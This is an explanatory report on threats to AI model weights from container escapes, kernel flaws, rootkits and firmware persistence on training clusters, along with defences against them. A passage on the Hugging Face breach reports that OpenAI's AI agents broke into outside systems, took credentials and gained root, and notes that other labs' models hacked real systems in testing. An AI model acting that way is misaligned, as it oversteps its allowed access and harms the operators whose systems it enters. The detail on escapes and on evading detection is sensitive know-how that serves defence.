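# Kernel-level and container persistence threats to the security of AI model weights

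## Where do model weights sit in a training cluster, and who might steal them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers, usually over weeks or months, until the model does its task well. The finished weights contain most of what the developer paid for, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer.

Developers train and run large models on clusters, which are large groups of Linux servers in a data centre, joined by fast networks. Each server, or host, has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and every other program on the machine. Jobs usually run in containers, packaged programs that share the host's kernel, which keeps them apart from one another. Sharing a kernel is fast and efficient, but an intruder who gets from a container into the kernel may be able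 to read whatever the host is processing. Malicious code in the kernel can also hide from the host's owner and survive restarts and clean-ups, which is known as persistence. How much this threatens the weights depends on where they are, what form they are in, and who is trying to steal them.

### What a thief would be taking

The size of a model is its number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes that each one takes up. For one trillion parameters at two bytes each:

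10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

Developers often round the weights to one byte or half a byte each before deploying a model, which shrinks this one to 1 terabyte or 500 gigabytes. Training takes far more space. In a common set-up, each parameter needs two bytes for itself, two for its gradient (the direction of the next adjustment) and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes in all, but a thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 terabytes of weights.

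In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. It argued that their size helps defenders, because large unauthorised copies are easier to notice or block. This applies to copies sent over a network, but much less to copies made by someone in the building, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket.

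RAND's main reason for worrying about the weights in particular is cost. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model can generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) for less than half a cent. Those prices are old, but running a model still costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to make one. Someone who has the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which they may be able to work out from the weights. Stolen copies can't be recalled, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute the result at scale.

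RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than the rest of a model, such as the architecture, which an engineer can memorise and many colleagues need to know. A trillion weights are too many to memorise, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the full set.

### From storage to accelerator

A long training run saves its weights at regular intervals so that a broken machine does not erase weeks of work. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, sits in a storage system, a separate set of servers full of drives. These systems commonly encrypt the data they hold, which is known as encryption at rest. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but it does little against an intruder who has a training job's credentials, because the storage system decrypts the data for any program that presents those credentials.

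When the job starts or resumes, each host fetches its part of the checkpoint over the network. Cloud storage services normally encrypt this traffic, but the fast private file systems in many clusters may not. The host loads the weights into its main memory, then copies them into the memory of its accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. The weights are ordinarily unencrypted in both places. An accelerator has to multiply weights with data many trillions of times a second, and the known methods of calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. Confidential computing instead uses hardware to shield memory from the host's own kernel, but an operator has to enable it.

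During training, the accelerators also continually exchange weights and gradients over a dedicated network, which operators often leave unencrypted for speed. At the next checkpoint, the weights return to storage, which encrypts them again.

No single chip holds a model of this size. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard accelerator for training, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights fill 25 of them. The 16 terabytes of a training run fill 200, or 25 hosts with eight chips each, and real runs use many more. An intruder on one training host will therefore find only a slice of the model in memory at any given moment. This gives limited protection, because some common training methods send each host the slices it lacks as the calculation reaches them, and the intruder may be able to use the job's credentials to read the entire checkpoint. A single host serving the finished model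 to users can hold all the weights if it has newer chips. Both Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory, and eight of them together have 2.3 terabytes.

### The layers of a host

A processor runs software in one of two modes. In user mode, a program can access only the memory that the kernel has assigned to it, and it has to ask the kernel to do anything else, such as open a file or send data. Kernel mode has no such limits. Programs run by an administrator, which Linux calls root, still run in user mode, but the kernel grants them almost any request, including a request to load new code into the kernel unless the operator has restricted this. An attacker who gains root on a host can therefore often gain control of its kernel.

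A container is a group of ordinary programs to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, network connections and list of running programs. The kernel also restricts root inside a container, which should be much less powerful than root on the host. A virtual machine is more thoroughly separated. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a small program called a hypervisor isolates it from other virtual machines on the same hardware. An intruder who captures a virtual machine's kernel controls that virtual machine but would still have to get past the hypervisor to control the physical server. Cloud companies rent out accelerators both as virtual machines and as whole physical servers, so how much an intruder gains by capturing a kernel varies between clusters.

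A cluster scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, decides which host runs each job and often supplies the job's credentials. Someone who controls the scheduler may be able to start programs across the cluster without attacking a kernel.

The accelerator driver is software that runs partly in the kernel, sends work to the accelerator and manages the accelerator's memory. Firmware is software stored in the hardware itself. Main boards, network cards, drives and accelerators all have firmware, which runs before or beneath the operating system and remains after the operating system is reinstalled.

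### Why the kernel can ordinarily read everything

The kernel isolates the programs on a host from one another. It maintains the page tables that translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, and one program cannot read another's data because its tables don't map to that data. Code running in the kernel can change these tables, so anyone who controls the kernel can read the memory of every program on the host, including programs in containers.

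Encrypting the files does not change this, because software must decrypt the weights before the host can use them. From then on, the unencrypted weights are in memory that the kernel controls, usually with the key nearby. Having the training job decrypt the weights itself, with a key that is never given to the storage system, would help protect them from a thief in that system but would do little against one in the host's kernel. Accelerator memory is physically separate, but its driver runs in the kernel, so control of the kernel normally extends to the accelerators.

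The kernel's power has limits. Confidential computing aims to stop the kernel from reading what the host processes. On a host that runs virtual machines, the kernel inside one virtual machine has no direct power over the others. A host's kernel also does not control the storage system or the rest of the cluster, so an intruder who controls it can reach them only as far as the credentials on that host allow. How much access those credentials give depends on how the developer set up the cluster, and it may determine whether the intruder gets part of a model or all of it.

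### Who might try

Taking over a kernel requires skill, and the people who might want to steal a model's weights vary widely in how much they have. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can likely stop attackers of the matching capacity.

| Attacker capacity | Typical case | Rough ceiling for one operation | Level that can likely stop it |
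|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

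RAND's typical cases are only illustrations, and its fuller definitions take precedence over them. The five capac
levels are points on a continuum, and each includes the capabilities of those below it. OC3 covers an especially varied group, including organised criminals, disgruntled employees and terrorists.

The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. Eight were rated likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed fairly well about the three lower classes and much less about the two upper ones.

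That disagreement is a problem because the upper two matter most for national security and the public evidence about them is poor. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND reasonably concluded that a count of detected operations would understate what such attackers can do. The experts were close to consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider whose job gives access to the weights can steal them without breaking into a kernel.

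### The public record

Much of the news about stolen AI models concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, rather than the theft of weights. Companies legitimately distill their own models. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models. MeriTalk puts the scale at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

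RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways to steal model weights, so the literature on distillation and weight theft overlaps, but the two have little in common technically. In distillation, the copier sends questions to the model as a customer would, never needs access to the developer's hosts, and must still pay to train an imitation. Securing kernels and containers does nothing to prevent this.

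The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented case of model weight theft, in the narrow sense, as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company was sharing with approved researchers, appeared on the open internet. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked through a customer with early access. RAND counts these as one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks seem to have started with someone who had legitimate access, as does the best-known criminal case. In 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI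 secrets* (2026) recalls. The charges did not allege a theft of model weights.

The closest case to a theft of weights by outsiders occurred in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders first used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company later found that this breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that the intruders accessed a few customers' unfinished model weights.

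In a second breach on 24 October, attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and ran their own job on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks attributed the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, which would suggest OC3 on RAND's scale, and linked the attacks to a wider trade in hijacked access to language models. If that is right, the attackers wanted computing time to resell, and the weights were incidental.

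This can hardly be called the first theft of a frontier model. The weights were unfinished and belonged to a few customers, no report connects them with a leading laboratory's own models, and access to a file does not prove that anyone took a complete copy. None of the accounts mentions a compromised kernel either. The attackers used stolen credentials and a weak supplier, which are both on RAND's list and require much less effort than compromising a kernel. The case does show that early assurances are unreliable. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, notes that Fireworks' first disclosure reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. The company had to correct that about a month later. The absence of confirmed thefts before 2026 is evidence, but it depends on victims detecting thefts and disclosing them.

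RAND's table has no row for the attacker in the other major breach of 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents reached production credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. That list does not include model weights. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta have since said that some of their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

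Two other figures from the same account matter more for host security. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and OpenAI reported root-level control of at least one. Running a program on a server gives far less access than controlling the server, and in a cluster full of containers, the kernel has to stop a running program from gaining that control.

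## How can a break-in to one container become control of the whole server?

An intruder who can run a program in a container still needs a container escape to control the server. A container escape is a way around the restrictions that the kernel places on the container. An intruder who becomes root on the host can usually reach every job there, and can install hidden malicious code such as VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux cloud servers.

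### Why a container is weaker than a virtual machine

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these, backed by millions of lines of code, and all containers on a host share one running kernel. That kernel also enforces the containers' restrictions. A bug in its encryption code, for example, can therefore let a program in one container take over the kernel, which breaks the isolation of all the other containers too.

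Security specialists call most of these mistakes "local privilege escalation", meaning that someone who can already run programs on a machine can use them to become root. The label makes them sound minor, but Schneier (2026) points out in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* that "local" now includes every container on a shared Kubernetes host, every automated test of a stranger's code, and every AI agent in a container with command-line access.

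A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same mistake gives the intruder only that virtual machine. To reach the physical server, the intruder needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the host software that handles the virtual machine's disks and network traffic. This setup exposes much less code, but some of that code is still in the host's kernel, including KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Many cloud companies run containers inside virtual machines. An intruder who escapes from a container then controls the virtual machine but not the physical server. This protects other customers, but it does little to protect the weights if the training job is in the same virtual machine.

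### Kernels, toolkits and settings

Some escapes don't need a kernel flaw. The software that starts containers runs as root on the host, because it has to set up each container's restrictions before they apply. An intruder who can trick this software from inside a container may become root on the host.

An attacker who breaks into a container can also take control of the host if operators have given the container too much access. Operators can start a container in a "privileged" mode that lifts most of its restrictions, share sensitive host directories with it, or let it control the software that starts other containers. This is tempting on GPU clusters because a training container needs access to accelerators, fast network cards and large blocks of reserved memory, and granting it everything is quicker than working out the minimum.

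The fix for an escape depends on its cause. A kernel flaw usually requires a new kernel and a restart. An operator can often fix a flaw in the container software with an ordinary update. Patching does not correct unsafe settings, so someone has to review them.

### NVIDIAScape

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to Nvidia GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw (CVE-2025-23266) to a helper program that the toolkit ran as root on the host whenever a container started. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files the container starts from, so whoever wrote the image could take control of the helper and, through it, the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale.

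Wiz was most worried about AI cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU hosts, where one malicious customer could have stolen other customers' data and models. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable. This is a share of environments, not servers, so a company with one outdated host may count as much as a company with thousands. The figure also doesn't show how many of the vulnerable environments would run an image from an untrusted source, which an attack requires.

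Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which manages the toolkit across a cluster. Operators who couldn't update at once could switch off the optional feature that contained the flaw. Neither Wiz nor SC Media mentions any real attack that used the flaw.

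A laboratory that builds all its own images is less exposed to this kind of flaw than a cloud company that accepts images from strangers, but it is not safe. Wiz notes that an attacker could compromise a vulnerable host that is not reachable from the internet by tampering with a store of images or tricking a developer into running a malicious one. Wiz had also found a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier.

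### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a flaw in the kernel itself. Developers introduced it in 2017 when they changed part of the kernel's encryption code to make it faster. It affected all the major distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that companies install). The security company Theori disclosed it on 29 April 2026.

To save time, the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in a page cache shared by all containers on the same host. Copy Fail, a kernel flaw, let an ordinary user change a few bytes in the cached copy of a file they were only allowed to read. By changing a program that runs with root's powers, the user could become root, and because the cache is shared, the change also affected files outside the user's own container. Many kernel flaws can be exploited only on certain versions or only some of the time. According to the finders' website, Copy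 Fail, this flaw could be exploited on the first attempt, without adjustment, on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE.

Theori (2026) announced that its AI code-analysis tool, Xint Code, had found the flaw in one hour. According to the finders' website, the work began with Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher, who suspected that the way the kernel passes cached files to its encryption code might hide a neglected type of bug. The tool then searched all of the encryption code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious problem it found. The one-hour figure therefore excludes Lee's idea and presumably the work of confirming the result, but it is still strikingly short for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for nine years.

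Defenders use file checkers to spot altered programs by comparing each file's fingerprint with a known good one. Copy Fail changes the cached copy of a file in memory and leaves the file on disk intact. The finders explain that common checkers read files through the same cache, so they would probably detect the change while the altered copy was still in memory. The claim in Schneier's post that such tools would detect nothing is therefore too strong. Once the kernel discards the altered copy or the server restarts, however, the fingerprints match again, and an investigator who examines the disk will find only the original file. A nightly check could easily miss such an attack. Linux also has an optional feature, IMA appraisal, which in its strictest form checks a program just before it runs and would have blocked the altered version.

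Attacks using Copy Fail were reported about a day after its public disclosure, so anyone who first heard of the flaw then had little time to act. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) dates Theori's report to the Linux security team to 23 March, the committed fix to 1 April, and the disclosure to 29 April, with a working exploit public within 24 hours. By 30 April the university was relaying reports of real attacks and a count of 91 known exploits. CyberInsider reports that CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws and gave US federal agencies until 15 May to address it. A thread on a forum for the patching tool BigFix, *Will CVE-2026-31431 be added to Content Modification*, dates the listing to 1 May.

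Copy Fail's severity score was only 7.8, well below NVIDIAScape's. Scores are lower for flaws that require the attacker to already be able to run programs on the machine. Everyone with a container on a shared host can already do this, so the score understates the danger there. The University of Toronto advised its staff to protect especially shared servers and container hosts. UCLA warned about Kubernetes clusters and cloud notebook platforms, which let researchers write and run code in a web browser. An AI developer's research cluster often has both Kubernetes and notebook platforms, and many employees run experimental code on it, some of it downloaded, alongside one another's jobs.

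### The escapes that followed

Another kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, became public on 8 May, nine days after Copy Fail. Ars Technica's *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* (2026) reports that it also let containers and untrusted users become root, and that the exploit worked reliably on virtually all distributions. Its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, published it after someone broke the agreed period of secrecy, according to a report in The Register that a reader quoted under Schneier's post. Most distributions had no official patch that day.

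The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) advised administrators to disable three parts of the kernel until patches arrived. On 13 May it advised keeping them disabled even on kernels protected against Dirty Frag, because those kernels could still be vulnerable to a variant called Fragnesia.

More container escapes followed. *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* (Krčmář) describes GhostLock, a flaw that lets any logged-in user escape from a container and become root. In August 2026, *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov) reported that SCTPhantom had the same effect and had been in the kernel for 18 years.

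Attackers can also escape from virtual machines. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that a researcher earned $250,000 from Google in July for Januscape, a flaw in KVM. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, someone with root access inside a virtual machine could use the flaw to take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. The attack also required the host to allow "nested" virtualisation (virtual machines inside virtual machines), which an operator who doesn't need it can turn off.

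PwnEscape, a flaw disclosed in October, was in the part of the host's kernel that handles network traffic. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol during a hacking challenge set by the cloud company Vercel. Yibelo could read small pieces of the host's memory from inside a virtual machine on Vercel's live service, but took full control of a host only on pwn.ai's own test machines. Vercel reported that nobody in the challenge had read customers' files or secrets. Yibelo's firm found no misconfiguration in Vercel's set-up and considered it better hardened than the industry norm. Guyot's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (2026) reports that by 19 October some hosting companies had begun restarting their servers because of the flaw.

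A virtual machine is still a stronger barrier than a container, despite these cases. An intruder who uses Dirty Frag or GhostLock inside a virtual machine gains control of only that machine's own kernel. Januscape and PwnEscape were flaws in the narrower layer between the virtual machine and its host, and they show that this layer can fail even at a company that takes care over it. The age of the flaws is more worrying. Copy Fail had existed for nine years, Januscape for 16 and SCTPhantom for 18, so a well-funded attacker could have found and used any of them long before the public knew, though it is unknown whether anyone did. A laboratory that wants to stop the most capable attackers in RAND's ranking should assume that they know of at least one kernel flaw that has no patch yet.

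### Fast patching and long training runs

A kernel fix normally takes effect only after a restart. Live patching, which replaces parts of a running kernel, covers only some fixes. Restarts are awkward during a large training run because the hosts' accelerators combine results each time the weights are updated. Restarting one host usually halts the run until that host returns or a spare replaces it, and the job then resumes from a checkpoint. Operators may also fear that a new kernel will conflict with the accelerator driver or network software partway through a run that has worked well for weeks.

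The lost time costs less than one might expect. Suppose that a run uses 16,000 accelerators, that each costs $3 an hour, and that restarting every host takes two hours:

16,000 accelerators × 2 hours × $3 = $96,000

The prices and times are illustrative, but the result is about a tenth of one per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Large runs also stop often anyway. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators, 47 of them planned. An operator might reasonably wait a day or two for a planned stop, or longer to test a new kernel on a few spare hosts. But the cost of restarting is a poor reason to leave a serious flaw unpatched for the rest of a months-long run.

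Fast patching can't protect a server from a flaw that has no patch yet. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 26 October that six Linux flaws had become public, one with a working root exploit and no merged fix. The same month, *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a flaw that Anthropic had exploited to run commands as root on servers with a particular networking extension. Ubuntu and Red Hat still lacked fixes for it.

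After Dirty Frag, the kernel maintainer and Nvidia engineer Sasha Levin proposed a "killswitch" that would let administrators turn off a vulnerable kernel function without a restart. In a passage a reader quoted under Schneier's post, Levin wrote that "fleets stay exposed until a patched kernel is built, distributed, and rebooted into". A killswitch would be useful on a training cluster if the job doesn't need that function.

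### Keeping other people's code away from the weights

An operator can make many container escapes much less useful by giving each host to a single tenant (one customer, team or job), so that an intruder who escapes finds no one else's work on the machine. This costs little for large training jobs, which usually fill whole hosts anyway, but it is expensive for small experiments, because a job that needs only one of a host's eight accelerators leaves the other seven idle. A sensible compromise would be to let small jobs share hosts with one another but never with a job that handles valuable weights.

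This rule doesn't protect the weights if the intruder gets in through the training job itself, perhaps through a tampered software library, because the weights are then within reach without an escape. Single tenancy also doesn't stop an intruder from using any credentials on the host to reach the shared storage and the scheduler.

Virtual machines give stronger separation where tenants must share a server. Vercel calls small virtual machines the standard way to run untrusted code for AI agents. For GPU work, the operator usually assigns whole accelerators directly to a virtual machine. The arithmetic then runs at close to full speed because the hypervisor takes no part in it. The main difficulties are in engineering. Staff have to set up the fast links between accelerators and hosts to work inside the virtual machine, and spare accelerators become harder to move between jobs. Cloud companies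 already rent out large accelerators this way, so the difficulties are manageable. Vercel also warns that an agent may not need to break out of its virtual machine if the operator has overlooked one network path.

A sandboxed kernel is an intermediate option. gVisor, a widely used example that began at Google, handles most of a container's system calls itself, so the container has little direct contact with the host's kernel. Its developers keep a list of serious flaws relevant to Kubernetes and say gVisor's design stops 96% of them, including Copy Fail and GhostLock. The percentage is not a neutral measure, because the developers chose the entries themselves and none appears to match NVIDIAScape.

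Only four of the 109 flaws on the list got past gVisor's design, but they are more informative for an AI developer than the rest because two of them involved GPUs. One let a malicious image read files on the host, and the other exposed tenants' data on shared GPUs. gVisor's developers have patched both and note that a virtual machine would have prevented them. GPUs are a weak point because containers need access to them, and gVisor passes many of the containers' requests to Nvidia's driver in the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls also run more slowly under gVisor, although this matters less for long GPU calculations. For work with valuable weights, a virtual machine or a dedicated host is the better choice.

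Operators can also remove kernel features that their jobs don't use. E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, says it avoided Copy Fail partly because it had left the vulnerable feature out of its kernels, and that almost nothing legitimate uses the feature. According to Schneier's post, even the strictest of Kubernetes' standard security profiles did not block the system call involved in Copy Fail, so operators had to write their own filter.

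Removing features has almost no effect on speed, but someone has to test that training, storage and monitoring still work without them, and repeat the tests when the software changes. A GPU host can't be stripped down as far as a simple web server because it needs the accelerator driver and fast networking, which are large and privileged code.

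## How does malicious code stay hidden on a server, and what removes it?

An intruder who gains root access to a server can soon lose it if an administrator notices an unfamiliar program or restarts the machine. To keep access, the intruder must both hide the malicious code (concealment) and make it survive a restart (persistence).

Attackers often use separate tools to get in, hide and persist. Copy Fail gave its user root access but didn't hide it. A rootkit, malicious code that hides itself and other activity, is useful only after an attacker has gained control of the machine. Many rootkits also vanish at the next restart unless something reloads them. Defenders have to address each part, because patching Copy Fail stops new attackers from using it but doesn't remove an intruder who already has.

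### Where hidden code can live

The simplest hiding place is an ordinary program in user mode. *North Korean Hackers Deploy New Linux Espionage Toolkit* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers put a backdoor (a concealed way in) inside HAProxy, a legitimate program that distributes web traffic among servers, to spy on South Korean car and media companies over long periods. An administrator who lists the server's running programs sees HAProxy, which is supposed to be there.

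BPFDoor, a backdoor in telecom networks, also runs in user mode. *What the BPFDoor backdoor tells us about attacks on the network edge* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as hard to find. The backdoor uses a long-standing Linux packet filter to wait for a signal from its operator, so a scan for open network ports doesn't reveal it.

A user-mode rootkit inserts its own code into other programs as they start, including the administrator's tools, which then leave the intruder's files and programs out of their lists. A tool that doesn't load the inserted code still lists them.

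A loadable kernel module is code, usually a driver, that an administrator adds to a running kernel. A malicious module has all the kernel's powers, so it can falsify the information the kernel gives every program on the host, including security software. It can hide programs, files, connections and itself. However, modules are difficult to write because they depend on details that change between kernel versions, and a mistake can crash the host and prompt an engineer to investigate.

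eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, which checks each one first to make sure that it can't crash the system. Many security products use it to watch what a host is doing. A malicious eBPF program can watch the same events and alter some of what other programs see. It can do less than a module, because it is limited to the functions that the kernel offers it. Its advantage for an attacker is that Linux systems that accept only signed modules don't generally demand a signature for eBPF programs.

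Code can also hide in the boot process. When a server starts, its firmware runs a bootloader, which loads the kernel. Malicious code in the bootloader can alter the kernel before any security software is running, so it can hide anything a malicious kernel module could. The British cyber agency NCSC analysed one example, RayInitiator, which attackers installed in the bootloader of Cisco firewalls. It survived restarts and firmware upgrades. The affected models dated from 2012 and, unlike Cisco's newer ones, did not check the signatures of their boot software.

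Firmware is the lowest of these layers, and malicious code in the main board's firmware can tamper with everything that starts after it. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators control the server remotely. An intruder who controls it operates outside the server's operating system.

### What each clean-up removes

The table assumes that the operator reinstalls from a clean image and does not copy the old disk's contents to the new one.

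| Where the code lives | Replacing the container | Restarting the host | Reinstalling the system | Replacing the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program inside a container | Removed | Usually removed | Removed | Removed |
| Program on the host | Survives | Survives if the host starts it automatically | Removed | Removed |
| Kernel module | Survives | Survives if something reloads it | Removed | Removed |
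| eBPF program | Survives | Survives if something reloads it | Removed | Removed |
| Bootloader on the disk | Survives | Survives | Survives if the installer leaves the boot area alone | Removed |
| Main-board or management-controller firmware | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The table covers each piece of code separately, but a careful intruder will leave more than one. A program removed with its container comes back if the intruder has also altered the image that the container starts from. An intruder who controls the scheduler can use it to reinfect rebuilt hosts. Stolen credentials still work after all four clean-ups, so the operator has to revoke them separately.

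The "replacing the container" column matters most on an AI cluster, where the scheduler creates and deletes containers all day and a small test may last only minutes. This turnover removes only malicious code that stayed inside its container. An intruder who escapes from a five-minute job stays on the host until someone cleans it, perhaps months later, and can read the memory of each new container that the scheduler places there. Deleting the original container may even help the intruder by destroying evidence of how the break-in happened.

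### VoidLink

VoidLink combines several of these layers in one tool. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) describes a small set of Linux malware samples that the security company found in December 2025. Many still contained the developers' debugging information, so Check Point judged them unfinished. VoidLink has a core program that runs on the infected server, plugins that the operator can add, and a web dashboard for controlling many infected servers at once. A second report, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), concludes that AI wrote almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction.

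VoidLink's developers built it for rented servers. It could recognise whether it was running on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud or Tencent Cloud, and the developers planned to add Huawei, DigitalOcean and Vultr. It also detected whether it was in a Docker container or under Kubernetes, and which security products were on the machine. On a closely watched server, it worked more slowly to attract less attention.

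Check Point counted 37 plugins for VoidLink. They collect passwords and keys, map the network, look for ways out of a container, spread to other servers and delete traces from logs. VoidLink was less complete than that number implies. One plugin is a test that does nothing, several are near-duplicates, and one meant to exploit an old kernel flaw wouldn't have worked because the developers had compiled it for a Mac.

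None of the plugins that Check Point lists is specific to accelerators or model files, but a thief could still steal weights with the plugins that collect credentials and copy files. The samples also contained an unfinished feature for passing messages between infected machines. On a training cluster, where many hosts have no direct connection to the internet, this feature could let a single connected host relay messages for the rest.

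VoidLink has three kinds of rootkit, which run in user mode, as a kernel module or through eBPF. The kind it uses depends on the kernel's version and features. Check Point notes that eBPF lets it hide on newer, locked-down systems without a traditional kernel module. The operator can choose which programs, files and connections to hide.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* is based on the rootkits' leaked source code and installation scripts. The company found at least four generations of the code, written for systems from CentOS 7 to Ubuntu 22.04. In the later generations, a kernel module did most of the hiding, and an eBPF program hid network connections from one common administrative tool because an earlier method had made the kernel unstable. The developers also disguised the module as a legitimate hardware driver.

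VoidLink's methods for persisting are more ordinary than its methods for hiding. Its plugins add it to the services and scheduled jobs that Linux starts automatically, or make it load with other programs. A script in Elastic's collection reloaded the kernel module at every boot. All of these are on the system disk, and neither company describes a part of VoidLink in the bootloader or firmware, so reinstalling the host from a clean image should remove it. The operator would still have to replace any credentials VoidLink had collected and check other hosts it might have spread to.

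### Has anyone used it?

Check Point had seen no real infections when it published its first report on 13 January 2026. On 10 February, Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, reported several victims between September 2025 and January 2026, mostly in technology and some in financial services. It attributed the activity to a group it calls UAT-9921, which got into servers with stolen credentials or through flaws in Java software and then installed VoidLink.

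The two reports are compatible, even though the earliest victims predate Check Point's samples. Talos thinks these victims had version 1.0 and the development documents Check Point found belong to version 2.0. It could not rule out that the activity was part of authorised security exercises. VoidLink logs its operators' actions and gives them different levels of permission, two features that Talos considers crucial for operations under legal and corporate oversight and seldom sees in similar frameworks.

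Elastic's evidence of operational use is less direct and weaker than Talos's reports of victims. Scripts in the leaked collection contained real Alibaba Cloud addresses and settings for a particular installation, and some modules had been compiled for specific kernel versions. Elastic concludes that the developers were using VoidLink against real targets. The files do show that somebody ran the code on real machines, but those machines could have been the developers' own test servers.

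No published account connects VoidLink with an AI laboratory or with the theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring because Talos doesn't name the victims, and those it describes as "technology" could include AI companies. But the attackers scanned whole blocks of network addresses, which Talos took as a sign that the group had no specific target. An operation against one laboratory's weights would probably be more selective.

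### The computer beside the computer

A management controller has its own processor, memory and network connection. According to CISA (2023), it runs separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down, and operators often neglect its passwords, firmware updates and network isolation. The NSA warns that attackers can use its firmware to control a critical server remotely "while bypassing traditional security tools".

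In June 2025 CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's widely used MegaRAC management-controller software, to its catalogue of exploited flaws. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the firmware security company that found the flaw. Eclypsium explains that the flaw gave an attacker full administrative access without a password, which made it possible to restart the server, install malware or change the firmware itself.

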